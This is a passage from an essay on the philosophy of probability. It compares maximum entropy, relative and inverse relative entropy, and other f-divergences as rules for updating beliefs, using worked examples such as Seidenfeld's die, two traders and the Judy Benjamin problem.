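Higher entropy is supposed to mean a more even distribution, but the first distribution is more even when measured by side length, and the second is more even when measured by volume.

### Maximum entropy and the uniform prior

This matters for the maximum entropy method, which on a finite list amounts to minimising relative entropy from a uniform prior. Someone who uses the method does not supply her own prior. If she knows only what the foreman said about the cubes, she gets 0.35 when she works in sides and 0.0875 when she works in volumes. These are the two numbers from the first table, but here one person gets both, because changing the scale changes the uniform prior she starts from.

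The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed in *Entropy and Uncertainty* (1986) that the answers also vary with the algebra of possibilities, meaning the collection of events that someone's description can express. If we describe the throw of an ordinary die only by its top face and have no further information, maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/6. But suppose we also record whether the top number is smaller than, equal to or larger than the sum of the one or two side faces we can see. A 1 is always smaller than the sum, while a 6 can be smaller, equal or larger. Only fourteen combinations are possible, and one of them has a 1 on top while three have a 6, so the probability of a 1 is now 1/14 and that of a 6 is 3/14.

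Further information doesn't remove the difference. If we learn that the expected score is 4.5, the probability of a 1 is 0.054 on the first list and 0.032 on the second.

One could complain that nobody would describe a die this way. Halpern and Koller give an example where both descriptions are natural. We learn that half of all birds fly, and want to know the probability that some object is a bird.

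- If we use the properties "bird" and "flies", there are four combinations. Equal probabilities for all four already fit the information, so the object is a bird with probability 1/2.
- If we use "bird" and "flying bird", there are only three cases: a flying bird, a bird that doesn't fly, and something that isn't a bird. Equal probabilities fit the information here too, and the object is a bird with probability 2/3.

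The second description leaves out whether things other than birds fly, which seems irrelevant to the question. Someone with a prior probability for "bird" would keep it under either description, provided she already thought that half of all birds fly.

### Jaynes's background measure

For continuous quantities, Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, repaired the formula for entropy by adding a second function m(x), often called a background measure. We can see where it comes from by replacing the continuous scale with a large number n of points. Let m(x) be the density of the points, so that a small interval dx contains about n × m(x) × dx of them. A distribution with density p then gives each point near x a probability of about p/(n × m), and the entropy of the whole list of points is approximately

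ln n − ∫ p × ln(p/m) dx

The first term, ln n, grows without limit as we add points. Duersch and Catanach give this as the reason the entropy of a density is not the limit of the entropies of finer and finer lists. But ln n is the same for every p, so we can drop it when we compare distributions. The remaining term is minus the relative entropy of p from m, which doesn't depend on the scale.

The corrected formula gives the woman the same answer in sides and in volumes once she has chosen m. Her answer is 0.35 if she thinks of the points as equally spaced marks on a ruler, which makes m uniform in side, and 0.0875 if she thinks of them as equally spaced marks on a balance, which makes m uniform in volume. Jaynes took m to describe complete ignorance and wanted to derive it from the symmetries of the problem, as he later did for Bertrand's chord, but the cube factory has no symmetry that would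 determine m.

Dimitrov (2007), in *On Shannon-Jaynes Entropy and Fisher Information*, concludes that the need for m turns the method from a rule for assigning probabilities into a rule for updating them. He argues that Claude Shannon's derivation of entropy leaves room for such weights on finite lists too. This seems right, and it makes Jaynes's correction less helpful to someone who hoped to get probabilities from the information alone, because she has to supply m, which is then the prior she changes as little as possible.

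### How much independence is possible?

Halpern and Koller prove that no useful method can do without a prior and still give the same answers under every description. They consider any procedure that starts from an information set and narrows it to a smaller set of distributions. Its conclusions are the statements true of every distribution in the smaller set. A fair translation from one description to another must preserve logical relations, so that one event entails another exactly when the first event's translation entails the second's. They call a procedure representation independent if its conclusions still hold under every such translation.

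Suppose a procedure of this kind concludes, from no information, that an object has a probability of more than 0.05 of being colourful. We can take a list of twenty mutually exclusive shades, plus "colourless". One fair translation turns "colourful" into "scarlet", another turns it into "olive", and so on for all twenty. Each shade must then have a probability of more than 0.05, so the twenty probabilities add up to more than 1. A smaller bound fails too, since we can use a longer list of shades. So does an upper bound below 1, because it implies a lower bound above 0 on "not colourful".

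The theorem extends this to all information that some event is certain. If that event settles whether another event happens, the procedure can conclude so. Otherwise it can conclude only that the other event's probability lies between 0 and 1. When the information is about probabilities, the procedure can go slightly further, but Halpern and Koller's example of this is a procedure that treats "at least 1/4" as "at least 1/3". They also show that a representation-independent procedure can't treat unrelated propositions as independent by default. A stronger requirement is that conclusions never change when we add statements that link the old vocabulary to a new one but imply nothing new in the old vocabulary. A procedure that meets this requirement can conclude almost nothing beyond what the information logically implies.

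These results don't apply to minimal-change updating, because it starts from a prior as well as an information set. Halpern and Koller show that updating by relative entropy gives matching conclusions under two descriptions exactly when the priors match. The fault they find in maximum entropy therefore comes from the uniform prior. Dividing every face of a die into two equal parts does no harm, since a uniform prior over the twelve parts still gives each face 1/6. The fourteen views are a problem because they divide the faces unequally.

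One response is to accept the dependence and say that a choice of language carries information about the world. Halpern and Koller have some sympathy for this, but they raise a good objection. Suppose one agent has sensors for temperature and motion, another has sensors for colour and distance, and neither has observed anything yet. If their vocabularies fixed their beliefs, they could disagree about how far away a tree is, and they would have to change their minds if they swapped sensors, even before observing anything.

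As a compromise, they propose deciding in advance which translations are reasonable, perhaps allowing "colourful" to become "red, blue or green" but not allowing "red" to become "sparrow", and then choosing a set of priors that match under those translations. The more translations we allow, the larger the set has to be and the weaker the conclusions become. This helps someone who has only the foreman's report see what she would have to assume. The voter doesn't need it, because she already has probabilities for the three candidates.

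### Paris's defence of maximum entropy

Paris (2014), in *What You See Is What You Get*, denies both that maximum entropy depends on language and that it rests on the principle of insufficient reason. He replies to Seidenfeld that the two descriptions of the die don't express the same knowledge, since the second includes only the information that exactly one of fourteen things will happen. He argues that critics apply the method to that information alone, then make the resulting 1/14 look absurd by bringing in facts about dice that they had left out.

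Paris argues that 1/14 is not absurd in itself by imagining a solid with fourteen numbered faces about which we know nothing else. Most people would accept 1/14 for face 1. If we grouped the faces into six events, one of which was "face 1", treating the events as equally likely would give face 1 a probability of 1/6, and that answer would look wrong instead. The symbols are the same as in Seidenfeld's example, and only our knowledge of what they stand for has changed.

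Paris is right that a method can't use knowledge that nobody has given it. Maximum entropy is also independent of language in a precise sense. According to Halpern and Koller, Paris showed in earlier work that its answers don't change when we add propositions that don't appear in the information, whereas the answers we get by choosing the centre of the information set can change.

But the six-way description of the die is just as incomplete. It specifies only that exactly one of six things will happen, and leaves out the die's regular shape. Its answer looks sensible because dice are regular. Paris suggests that if we think the comparison with the side faces is relevant, we should add the same comparison for every way of renumbering the faces, which brings the answer back to 1/6. This treats the faces fairly if we know that they are interchangeable, but then we are relying on a known symmetry.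 Paris admits that he can't say in general which knowledge is relevant, and that he has only a "gut feeling" that facts about his dog don't matter. If someone thinks the fourteen-way description contains everything relevant, he tells her to accept 1/14 and not to blame the method. For the cubes, she would still have to choose between side and volume herself.

Paris argues that maximum entropy satisfies only a special version of the principle of insufficient reason, and he considers this version "above criticism". Under it, if we can relabel the propositions so that their logical relations and the information stay the same, a proposition must have the same probability as the one that takes its place. Suppose we know only that p and q are both true with probability 1/3. We can rearrange the other three combinations of truth values for p and q without changing this information, so each of them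 gets 2/9. Paris adds that many other methods satisfy the same condition, and that none of them has to be based on a higher principle of insufficient reason.

This condition never produces a contradiction within one language. But when we have no information, we can rearrange the most detailed possibilities in any way, and the condition gives each possibility equal probability. So Paris's condition amounts to the principle of indifference for whatever list the language provides, and the probability of a red counter still depends on which colour words the woman with the bag has. Maximum entropy may well have another foundation. Paris and his colleague Alena Vencovská derived it from a set of common-sense requirements, whereas Dimitrov notes that an older derivation, by Aleksandr Khinchin, assumes that entropy is highest when all probabilities are equal. Neither derivation determines which list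 of possibilities to use.

The knowledge that Paris wants us to include can conveniently go in the prior. Someone who has examined the die and gives each face a probability of 1/6 can divide the faces into Seidenfeld's fourteen views and split each face's probability among its views however she likes. If she then learns that the expected score is 4.5 and minimises relative entropy from this prior, the probability of a 1 is 0.054 whether she uses the six faces or the fourteen views.

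## Which measure of distance makes a change the smallest?

Every f-divergence gives the same answer on every scale. But there are infinitely many f-divergences, and two people who minimise different ones can end up with different beliefs. A change is the smallest only by some measure, so anyone who recommends minimal change also has to defend a choice of measure.

### One comparison and three smallest changes

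A woman thinks a die is fair. She then learns, as in Zhao's example, that the probability of a 1 is at least as high as the probabilities of a 3, 4 and 5 added together. Her prior gives 1/6 to face 1 and a total of 1/2 to faces 3, 4 and 5, so she has to change it. Each row of the table shows the smallest change that fits what she learned, according to one of the three measures.

| New beliefs about faces 1 to 6 | Squared distance | Relative entropy | Inverse relative entropy |
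|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/6, 1/9, 1/9, 1/9, 1/6) | 0.0370 | 0.0959 | **0.0872** |
| (0.317, 0.183, 0.106, 0.106, 0.106, 0.183) | 0.0343 | **0.0936** | 0.0895 |
| (0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2) | **0.0333** | 0.0960 | 0.0967 |

All three measures make rolling a 1 as likely as rolling a 3, 4 or 5. The new information is not about faces 2 and 6, but only inverse relative entropy leaves their probabilities unchanged.

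We can derive the first two rows together. Let the prior probabilities be a = 1/6 for face 1, b = 1/2 for faces 3, 4 and 5 combined, and c = 1/3 for faces 2 and 6 combined.

1. An f-divergence keeps the old proportions inside each of these three cells, so we only need the new probability of each cell.
2. The nearest distribution only just fits the news. If it made a 1 strictly more likely than the other three faces, we could go back a little towards the prior and still fit. So face 1 gets some probability p, faces 3, 4 and 5 together also get p, and faces 2 and 6 get 1 − 2p.
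3. The distance is then a × f(p/a) + b × f(p/b) + c × f((1 − 2p)/c). Setting its derivative to zero gives f′(p/a) + f′(p/b) = 2 × f′((1 − 2p)/c).

For inverse relative entropy, f(x) = −ln x and f′(x) = −1/x. The condition becomes (a + b)/p = 2c/(1 − 2p), and because a + b + c = 1, this simplifies to p = (a + b)/2 = 1/3. The remaining 1/3 stays on faces 2 and 6.

For relative entropy, f(x) = x ln x and f′(x) = ln x + 1. The condition becomes p/√(ab) = (1 − 2p)/c, so p = √(ab)/(2√(ab) + c), or about 0.317.

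The condition in step 3 also explains why the unmentioned faces move. The news multiplies the probability of face 1 by one factor and that of faces 3, 4 and 5 by another, and the factor for faces 2 and 6 has to be an average of those two. With inverse relative entropy, the two factors are 2 and 2/3, and the average is their harmonic mean, which is exactly 1. With relative entropy it is the geometric mean, here 1.098. The f-divergence with f(x) = (x − 1)² uses the arithmetic mean. On a fair die this divergence is six times the squared distance, so it gives the third row, where the factor is 1.2.

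I don't think intuition settles which of these is the smallest change. Someone who thinks in amounts of probability will like the first row, where the only change is that 1/6 moves from one side of the comparison to the other. Someone who thinks in odds may prefer the second, where the odds of a 1 against a 2 go up by a factor of √3 and the odds of "3, 4 or 5" against a 2 go down by the same factor.

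In *A Kullback–Leibler View of Maximum Entropy and Maximum Log-Probability Methods*, Abbas, Cadenbach and colleagues trace two methods to this asymmetry between the entropies. When the prior is uniform, one is the maximum entropy method, and the other maximises the sum of the logarithms of the new probabilities.

### News on which all f-divergences agree

All f-divergences lead to Jeffrey's rule when the news gives a new probability for one event or, as Diaconis and Zabell (1982) proved in *Updating Subjective Probability*, for every cell of a partition. One of their examples has three trials, each of which can succeed or fail, and a person who thinks the order of the results doesn't matter. Suppose she gives each of the eight possible sequences a probability of 1/8, then raises the probability of exactly one success from 3/8 to 0.6. If she still thinks the order doesn't matter, each of the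 three sequences with one success gets 0.2, whichever f-divergence we use to measure the change.

Dominiak and colleagues extend the agreement to ranges of probabilities. If the patient with the prior (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) hears that the probability of improvement is between 0.7 and 0.9, minimizing any f-divergence sets it to 0.7 and gives (0.3, 0.42, 0.28). With proportional rescaling, the distance depends only on the new probability of improvement and grows as that probability moves away from her prior of 0.5, so it is smallest at 0.7.

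The measures can disagree when the news leaves open how to divide probability among three or more cells, as it did in the die comparison. Dominiak and colleagues prove that in any problem with at least three states, any two f-divergences lead to different beliefs after some piece of news, unless one is a rescaling of the other.

### Two traders with the same prior and the same news

Such disagreements can cost money. In an example by Dominiak and colleagues, two traders, Alice and Bob, share the prior (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) over three states of the economy. Two research institutes publish estimates, (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), and both traders accept that one of them is right. Alice minimises inverse relative entropy, while Bob minimises another f-divergence, which amounts to 1 − Σ √(prior × new).

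| Measure | Distance to (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | Distance to (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse relative entropy (Alice) | **0.2180** | 0.2332 |
| 1 − Σ √(prior × new) (Bob) | 0.0564 | **0.0545** |
| Relative entropy | 0.2393 | **0.2091** |
| Squared distance | 0.1550 | **0.1400** |

Alice adopts (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) and Bob adopts (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). (A footnote in the paper gives Alice's distance to the estimate she adopts as 0.29, which would make her choose the other one.)

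Each trader starts with five units of a good in every state and values x units at √x. Alice gives Bob 1.5 units in the second state in return for 0.15 in the first and 1 in the third. By their own new beliefs, the trade raises each trader's expected utility from 2.236 to about 2.260. But their holdings still add up to ten units in every state, and because √x grows more slowly as x increases, uneven shares have a lower total utility than equal ones. So whatever the true probabilities are, the trade lowers at least one trader's expected utility.

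Standard results in economics rule out such bets between people who have a common prior and only public information. If the institutes had published only a probability of 0.25 for the first state, Alice and Bob would both have moved to (0.25, 0.45, 0.3) and would have had no reason to trade.

A plain comparison has the same effect as a list of two estimates, which is an unusual kind of news. After the news about the die, a ticket that pays $100 on a 2 or a 6 is worth $33.33 to someone who minimises inverse relative entropy and $36.60 to someone who minimises relative entropy, so the first could sell it to the second for $35.

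### A distance inferred from choices

We might hope to find the right measure by writing down conditions that any reasonable way of updating should meet. Dominiak and colleagues begin with very weak ones, stated in terms of a person's choices between bets. Besides the usual axioms of expected utility, they need:

- **Compliance.** If the news is a single probability distribution, she adopts it.
- **Responsiveness.** Two pieces of news that no distribution fits together never leave her with the same beliefs.
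- **Informational Betweenness.** If a vague and a more precise message lead to the same beliefs, so does any message in between.

These axioms, together with two technical conditions called Extremeness and Weak Continuity, hold when she behaves as if she were moving to the nearest distribution by some measure of distance. We can learn about that measure by telling her that the truth is one of two distributions and counting the one she adopts as nearer. This ranks the distributions, but the size of the gaps between them has no meaning.

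If distance is defined by which distribution she adopts, it describes her behaviour but can't justify it. Saying she adopted a distribution "because it was nearer" only repeats that she adopted it. Squared distance and both entropies pass all these tests. None of the axioms relies on indifference.

### Keeping bets consistent

The next axiom, Informational Dynamic Consistency, rules out squared distance. It concerns two bets that differ only inside an event E. If a person prefers one before she learns a new probability for E, she must still prefer it afterwards.

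Suppose the patient can choose between a bet that pays $10 if her improvement is partial and one that pays $14 if it is complete. By her prior, these are worth $3.00 and $2.80. After she hears that improvement has a probability of 0.8, Jeffrey's rule makes them worth $4.80 and $4.48, so she still prefers the bet on partial improvement. Minimising squared distance instead gives her probabilities of (0.2, 0.45, 0.35), which make the bets worth $4.50 and $4.90. She would then switch bets, although she has learned nothing about whether an improvement would be partial or complete.

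Dominiak and colleagues prove that among measures that sum a separate convex term for each state, this axiom essentially leaves only the f-divergences. The result depends on that additive form. Relative entropy plus the square of inverse relative entropy is not an f-divergence, but it also leads to Jeffrey's rule, since both parts are smallest at the same point.

The principle of indifference supports this axiom, because equal likelihoods within E leave her odds there unchanged, and so her preference between the bets. But this only narrows her choice of distance to the f-divergences, and Alice and Bob each minimise one, so it doesn't decide between them.

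### Are unmentioned states irrelevant?

Dominiak and colleagues use two more axioms to get from the f-divergences to a single one. Scale Invariance concerns distributions that give two events the same total probability. If the patient finds 0.6 for partial and 0.2 for complete improvement nearer to her prior than 0.4 for each, then she must also find 0.3 and 0.1 nearer than 0.2 for each. (The printed axiom leaves out the condition of equal totals, but no distance could satisfy it without that.)

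Their theorem connects this axiom with the α-divergences, in which the ratio of new to old probability is raised to a power α, where 0 ≤ α < 1. Inverse relative entropy is the case α = 0, Bob's measure is α = 1/2, and the results approach those of relative entropy as α approaches 1. On the die, the probability of a 2 is 0.167 for α = 0 and 0.174 for α = 1/2, and it approaches 0.183 as α approaches 1. Relative entropy also satisfies Scale Invariance when the totals are equal, so this axiom can't be used to choose between the two entropies.

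Independence of Irrelevant Events requires that information comparing A with B leave the probabilities of everything outside A and B unchanged. Together with Scale Invariance, it rules out every measure of distance except inverse relative entropy. It is not enough alone, because some unusual f-divergences also keep the probabilities of the unmentioned states fixed.

The axiom looks harmless in the die example, but less so when the news is very surprising. Suppose a voter gives candidates A, B and C probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.49, and a forecaster says that A is at least as likely to win as B.

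| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse relative entropy | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.490 |
| Relative entropy | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.776 |

With inverse relative entropy, A's chances rise more than twenty-five-fold and C's don't change. With relative entropy, most of the probability B loses goes to C. If the voter has excellent reasons to think A is hopeless, she may well conclude that B must be nearly hopeless too, perhaps because of a scandal, and then C is the obvious winner. If she knows little about A but has solid evidence about C, she should leave C's chances unchanged. The comparison is the same in both cases, so whether C is irrelevant depends on what her prior is based on, although the axiom's name implies that it is.

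Another problem with inverse relative entropy is that its result jumps when a candidate's prior probability reaches zero. If A's prior is exactly zero, A can't gain any probability, so B must drop to zero to match it and C gets everything. Zhao's version of the rule does this explicitly. But if A's prior is one in a million and B's is 0.5, the same rule gives A a probability of about 0.25. Relative entropy has no such jump, since it gives C 0.997 when A's prior is one in a million and 1 when it is zero.

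### When the order of the news should not matter

Zhao derives inverse relative entropy without assuming any distance. The main axiom, Exchangeability, is that the order in which a person learns two comparisons should make no difference if the comparisons neither reinforce nor contradict each other. Roughly, this means that everything one comparison mentions lies on one side of the other or entirely outside it.

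Suppose the woman with the die also learns that a 3 is at least as likely as a 4 and 5 together. This comparison involves only outcomes on the right-hand side of the earlier one. The table gives her final probability for a 1.

| Measure | Comparison with 1 comes first | Comparison with 3 comes first | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse relative entropy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Relative entropy | 0.323 | 0.314 | 0.314 |

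With relative entropy, the order matters because the news about the 3 changes the total probability of faces 3, 4 and 5, so the comparison with a 1 starts from different probabilities. With inverse relative entropy, the news about the 3 only redistributes probability among those three faces and leaves their total unchanged.

This is a good argument against relative entropy for someone who remembers only her current beliefs. But someone who has recorded both comparisons can return to her original prior and apply them together, so their order doesn't matter.

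Zhao adds two simpler axioms. Stationarity requires a person to keep her beliefs if they already fit the news. Reduction requires her to cancel whatever both sides of a comparison share, so that "1 or 2 is at least as likely as 2, 3, 4 or 5" has the same effect as the original news about the die. The person has a positive reason to treat these two statements alike, since any probabilities that satisfy one satisfy the other. Zhao says the person has no reason to treat them differently, which makes the axiom sound like the principle of indifference.

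The three axioms fix everything except the probability p of face 1, which can lie between 1/3 and 2/3. Faces 2 and 6 keep their old probabilities, and faces 3, 4 and 5 share the rest equally. Indifference is a plausible reason for what the axioms fix inside the cells, since Zhao's reason for treating two unmentioned events alike is that the news has no bearing on how they compare. Indifference of this kind doesn't determine p, but the neutral rule, which Zhao does base on insufficient reason, sets it at 4/9.

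To get p = 1/3, Zhao needs a fourth axiom, Conservatism, under which the woman moves just enough probability to make the two sides equal. They end up equal because she stops as soon as her probabilities agree with the news, not because she applies indifference again. Zhao defends the axiom with an idea from the philosophy of belief revision, that one should give up as few old opinions as possible. The woman used to believe that "3, 4 or 5" was at least as likely as a 1, and now she learns the reverse. She can hold both opinions only if the two are equally likely.

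Zhao then proves that the four axioms together are equivalent to minimising inverse relative entropy after every comparison. The two entropies differ in exchangeability. Both satisfy conservatism, since minimising either one stops at equality.

Conservatism has one clear advantage over the neutral rule. If a person repeatedly hears that A is at least as likely as not-A and that not-A is at least as likely as A, their probability for A settles at 1/2 under the conservative rule but alternates between 2/3 and 1/3 forever under the neutral rule. More generally, Zhao proves that a conservative person who keeps hearing every comparison in a finite set will converge to beliefs that satisfy them all, provided that some distribution satisfies them all and assigns no probability to states the person had ruled out.

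Someone who hears two comparisons once each may end up with probabilities that violate the first. Suppose she starts from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), learns that state 2 is at least as likely as state 3, and moves to (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). She then learns that state 1 is at least as likely as state 2 and moves to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), which violates the earlier comparison. Zhao calls this recency bias. If she keeps hearing both comparisons, she approaches 1/3 for each state. The principle of indifference would give the same probabilities, but she approaches them because both comparisons contradict her prior.

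### Unrelated coins and the case for relative entropy

The best-known set of axioms leads to the other entropy. *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities* (2021) credits John Shore and Rodney Johnson with the idea of writing axioms for the updating method itself and not for a measure of information. Shore and Johnson, in *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, assume that a person minimises some function of her new beliefs and her prior. Duersch and Catanach summarise the axioms as follows:

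- **Uniqueness.** The news leads to one result.
- **Coordinate invariance.** The result doesn't depend on the scale.
- **System independence.** It makes no difference whether she treats independent quantities separately or together.
- **Subset independence.** If she divides the possibilities into groups, it makes no difference whether she updates and then conditions on a group, or conditions on the group first.

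System independence is the one on which the two entropies differ. Suppose a woman thinks that two unrelated coins are both fair. She then learns that each lands heads with a probability of 0.8. If she minimises relative entropy, her probability for two heads is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If she minimises inverse relative entropy, it is 0.671. Her probability that the second coin lands heads is then 0.839 if the first lands heads and 0.644 if it lands tails, so she now believes the coins are connected, although she learned nothing to suggest it.

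She would have avoided this by updating on one coin at a time. Each report then gives a new probability for a single event, so every f-divergence leads to Jeffrey's rule, and applying it twice gives 0.64. With inverse relative entropy, her beliefs therefore depend on whether the two reports come in one letter or in two. Relative entropy had the corresponding problem with the nested comparisons on the die.

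The original proof also contained a mistake that bears on indifference. Johnson and Shore (1983), in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation of the principle of maximum entropy"*, report that for finite lists the axioms do not imply minimising relative entropy from the prior. The proof needs one more axiom, Zhao's Stationarity, under which a person keeps her prior when it already fits the news. Someone who ignores her prior and always picks the distribution with the highest entropy satisfies the other four axioms on a finite list. Without Stationarity, then, the axioms allow a person to go back to equal probabilities every time.

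### Uffink's objection

Jos Uffink, a philosopher of physics, doubts that consistency can single out one method. In *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1997, first published in 1995), he reviews the uniqueness proofs and concludes that they are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. He finds that the reasonable part of the requirements also allows a family of rules based on the Rényi entropies, which generalise ordinary entropy with one adjustable parameter. The corresponding divergences rank distributions exactly as the α-divergences do.

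Much of the dispute is over the meaning of system independence. On a weak reading, it applies only to someone who already knows that the coins are independent. That knowledge is then part of the new information, and only one distribution keeps the coins independent and gives each a 0.8 probability of heads. It gives two heads a probability of 0.64. Every measure leads to this distribution, so the example no longer counts against inverse relative entropy. On a strong reading, a person must treat the coins as independent whenever nobody has mentioned a connection. Only the strong reading rules out the alternatives to relative entropy.

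Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, also find that Shore and Johnson's axioms allow a one-parameter family of entropies. *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating* (2018) defends the strong reading, arguing that the alternatives introduce biases that are not in the data. The false connection between the coins is one such bias. Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, replies on behalf of practitioners that many real systems are strongly correlated, and recommends the wider family for those systems.

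Somazzi may well be right about physical systems. But a person who suspects that the same workshop bent both coins has a reason to connect them, and how strongly she should connect them depends on what she knows about workshops. Inverse relative entropy gives her 0.671 whether she suspects this or not. It seems better to put the suspicion into the prior and use a measure that treats unrelated things as unrelated, which favours relative entropy.

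*Learn your entropy from informative data* (2025) proposes choosing the parameter from data. It adds the axiom that a uniform distribution, being completely uninformative, can't be used to learn anything about the parameter. The Rényi entropies are the only family it considers that satisfies this axiom. The method helps a physicist with many measurements, but not the voter, who has heard only one forecast and has nothing from which to learn a parameter.

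Jeff Paris is more optimistic. In *Common sense and maximum entropy* (1998), he argues that a single common-sense principle is enough to characterise maximum entropy within a fairly narrow setting. But maximum entropy doesn't start from a person's own prior, so even if Paris is right, his result doesn't tell the woman with the die how to change her prior.

### No measure with both properties

The woman might like a measure that leaves faces 2 and 6 alone and also keeps unrelated coins unrelated. No f-divergence does both in general. Keeping the coins unrelated, for every prior and every pair of new probabilities, requires f′ to be a logarithm, which means relative entropy, and relative entropy moves faces 2 and 6. She has to decide which of the two properties matters more for the news she has. (The same conflict comes up in the Judy Benjamin problem, where the news is a conditional probability,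 and arguments about the accuracy of beliefs give further reasons for particular measures.)

Being indifferent between the measures doesn't solve this problem, because the average depends on which measures she includes, as it does with the side, area and volume of the cube. If she averages the answers from the two entropies, her probability for a 1 is 0.325, but if she also includes the f-divergence with f(x) = (x − 1)², it is 0.317.

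## What happens when the information is a conditional probability?

Private Judy Benjamin and her patrol are lost in a swamp during a war game. Half of the area belongs to their own side, the Blue Army, and half to the Red Army. Each half is divided into a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. Nobody in the patrol can read the map, so Judy gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. She then radios her headquarters and describes what the patrol remembers of its route. The duty officer answers that he doesn't know whether they have strayed into Red territory, but that if they have, the probability is 3/4 that they are in the Red Headquarters area. Then the radio goes dead. How probable should Judy now think it is that she is in Blue territory?

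Van Fraassen (1981), in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, borrowed Judy from the film *Private Benjamin* to test the rule of minimising relative entropy. He had presented the rule sympathetically the year before, and it seemed a good way to avoid jumping to conclusions. The officer doesn't report an event or give a probability for any of the four areas, so neither Bayes' rule nor Jeffrey's rule applies to the message. The information set contains every distribution in which Red Headquarters is three times as probable as Red Second Company.

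### Why Blue becomes more probable

Let x be Judy's new probability for Blue. The message fixes how she divides the remaining 1 − x between the two Red areas, and the two Blue areas stay equally probable, so only x is left to find. As with the voter's narrow wins and landslides, the relative entropy from her prior is the sum of a part between the cells and a part inside them:

x × ln(x/½) + (1 − x) × ln((1 − x)/½) + (1 − x) × d

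Here d is the relative entropy of the new division of Red (3/4 and 1/4) from the old one (1/2 and 1/2):

d = ¾ × ln(¾/½) + ¼ × ln(¼/½) ≈ 0.131

The first two terms are smallest when Blue stays at 1/2. But the change inside Red is weighted by the new probability of Red, so Judy can reduce the total by lowering Red's probability. Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(x/(1 − x)) = d. The odds of Blue against Red rise from 1 to e^0.131, or about 1.14, so Blue's probability x is about 0.533. Red Headquarters gets 0.351 and Red Second Company gets 0.117.

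Because d is a relative entropy, it is positive whenever the officer's figure differs from Judy's old conditional probability of 1/2. Any such figure therefore makes Blue more probable.

| Probability of Headquarters if in Red | New probability of Blue |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.500 |
| 3/4 | 0.533 |
| 7/8 | 0.578 |
| 0.99 | 0.654 |
| Approaching 1 | 0.667 |

Figures below 1/2 have the same effect, with the two Red areas exchanged. Van Fraassen joked that the danger of being in the enemy's headquarters area must be leading Judy into "wishful thinking".

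The rise looks wrong partly because the message seems to concern only the two Red areas, and partly because it is predictable. Suppose a bookmaker knows that Judy is about to hear some odds for the Red areas. He buys from her, for $50, a ticket that pays $100 if she is in Blue. If the officer says the odds are 3 to 1, he can sell it back to her for $53, and if the officer says they are even, he can sell it back for $50. He never loses money, and he doesn't need to know anything about where she is. Gaifman and Vasudevan (2012), in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, call updating methods with this kind of fault deceptive and argue that rational coherence rules them out.

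### Other measures of distance

Inverse relative entropy has the same two parts, but its weights come from the prior. The change inside Red is weighted by Red's old probability, 1/2, and Judy can't reduce that weight by shifting probability to Blue. She therefore leaves Blue at 1/2 and divides the other half into 3/8 and 1/8.

Minimizing squared distance raises the probability of Blue even more than minimizing relative entropy does. Wroński (2018), in *In Good Form*, calculates that it rises to 5/9 if Judy lists all four areas, and to 7/13 if she lists Blue as a single area. The table adds Bob's measure from the trading example.

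| Measure | Blue after "3 to 1" | Blue as the conditional probability approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse relative entropy | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 − Σ √(prior × new) | 0.517 | 0.667 |
| Relative entropy | 0.533 | 0.667 |
| Squared distance, Blue as one area | 0.538 | 0.625 |
| Squared distance, four areas | 0.556 | 0.667 |

Van Fraassen, Hughes and Harman (1986) moved the discussion on to rival rules in *A problem for relative information minimizers, continued*. In *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, Douven and Romeijn (2009) objected that every distance rule discussed for the problem made Red less probable, and that each did so by a different amount, with no principled ground for choosing between them.

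The right-hand column matters because of a reply by Peter Williams, an early defender of minimising relative entropy. Van Fraassen reports the reply in a footnote. If the conditional probability is exactly 1, Judy knows that she isn't in Red Second Company. Bayes' rule applies to that as an ordinary event, and it raises the probability of Blue to 0.5/0.75 = 2/3. If her answer is to change smoothly with the officer's figure, the probability of Blue has to rise above 1/2 before that figure reaches 1. Van Fraassen thought this might be the beginning of a justification for minimising relative entropy.

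This is a fair point against inverse relative entropy, which keeps Blue at 1/2 however close the figure comes to 1. If the officer had instead said that Red Second Company had a tiny probability, the same measure would have put Blue close to 2/3. But smoothness only requires Blue to rise for figures near 1, not at 3/4.

### Learning an "if"

Douven and Romeijn (2011) reject Williams's starting point. They think that hearing "if you are in Red, you are in Headquarters" can differ from just ruling out Red Second Company. Ruling out "A without B" always lowers the probability of A, unless A was impossible or already made B certain. In their example, two friends, Sarah and Marian, plan to have drinks at a hotel at sunset. Sarah thinks it may rain, but expects that they could then sit inside. Marian finds out that a wedding party will need the indoor area if it rains, and tells Sarah that if it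 rains, they can't have their drinks there. Sarah then rules out rain together with drinks at the hotel, but it would be silly of her to think rain less likely than before.

Other conditionals do change the probability of the "if" part. In another of their examples, Kate thinks that Henry may have robbed a jeweller but strongly doubts that he could shoot anyone. An inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him, and she becomes more confident that Henry isn't the robber. McNamara (2024) recalls a case of theirs in which the probability rises instead. Someone sees a friend buying ski clothes, then hears that the friend's father will take her skiing if she passed her exam, which makes it more likely that she passed.

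Douven and Romeijn think Judy is in Sarah's position. They therefore require that

- Red Headquarters becomes three times as probable as Red Second Company,
- the odds inside each of the Red areas and inside Blue stay the same, and
- the probability of Red stays the same, since she has heard nothing that seems relevant to it.

These conditions fix her new beliefs as 1/2 for Blue, 3/8 for Red Headquarters and 1/8 for Red Second Company. Richard Bradley proposed this procedure, called Adams conditioning, in 2005. It is a special case of Jeffrey's rule, because the third condition supplies the missing probability. Douven and Romeijn also show that minimising inverse relative entropy gives the same result.

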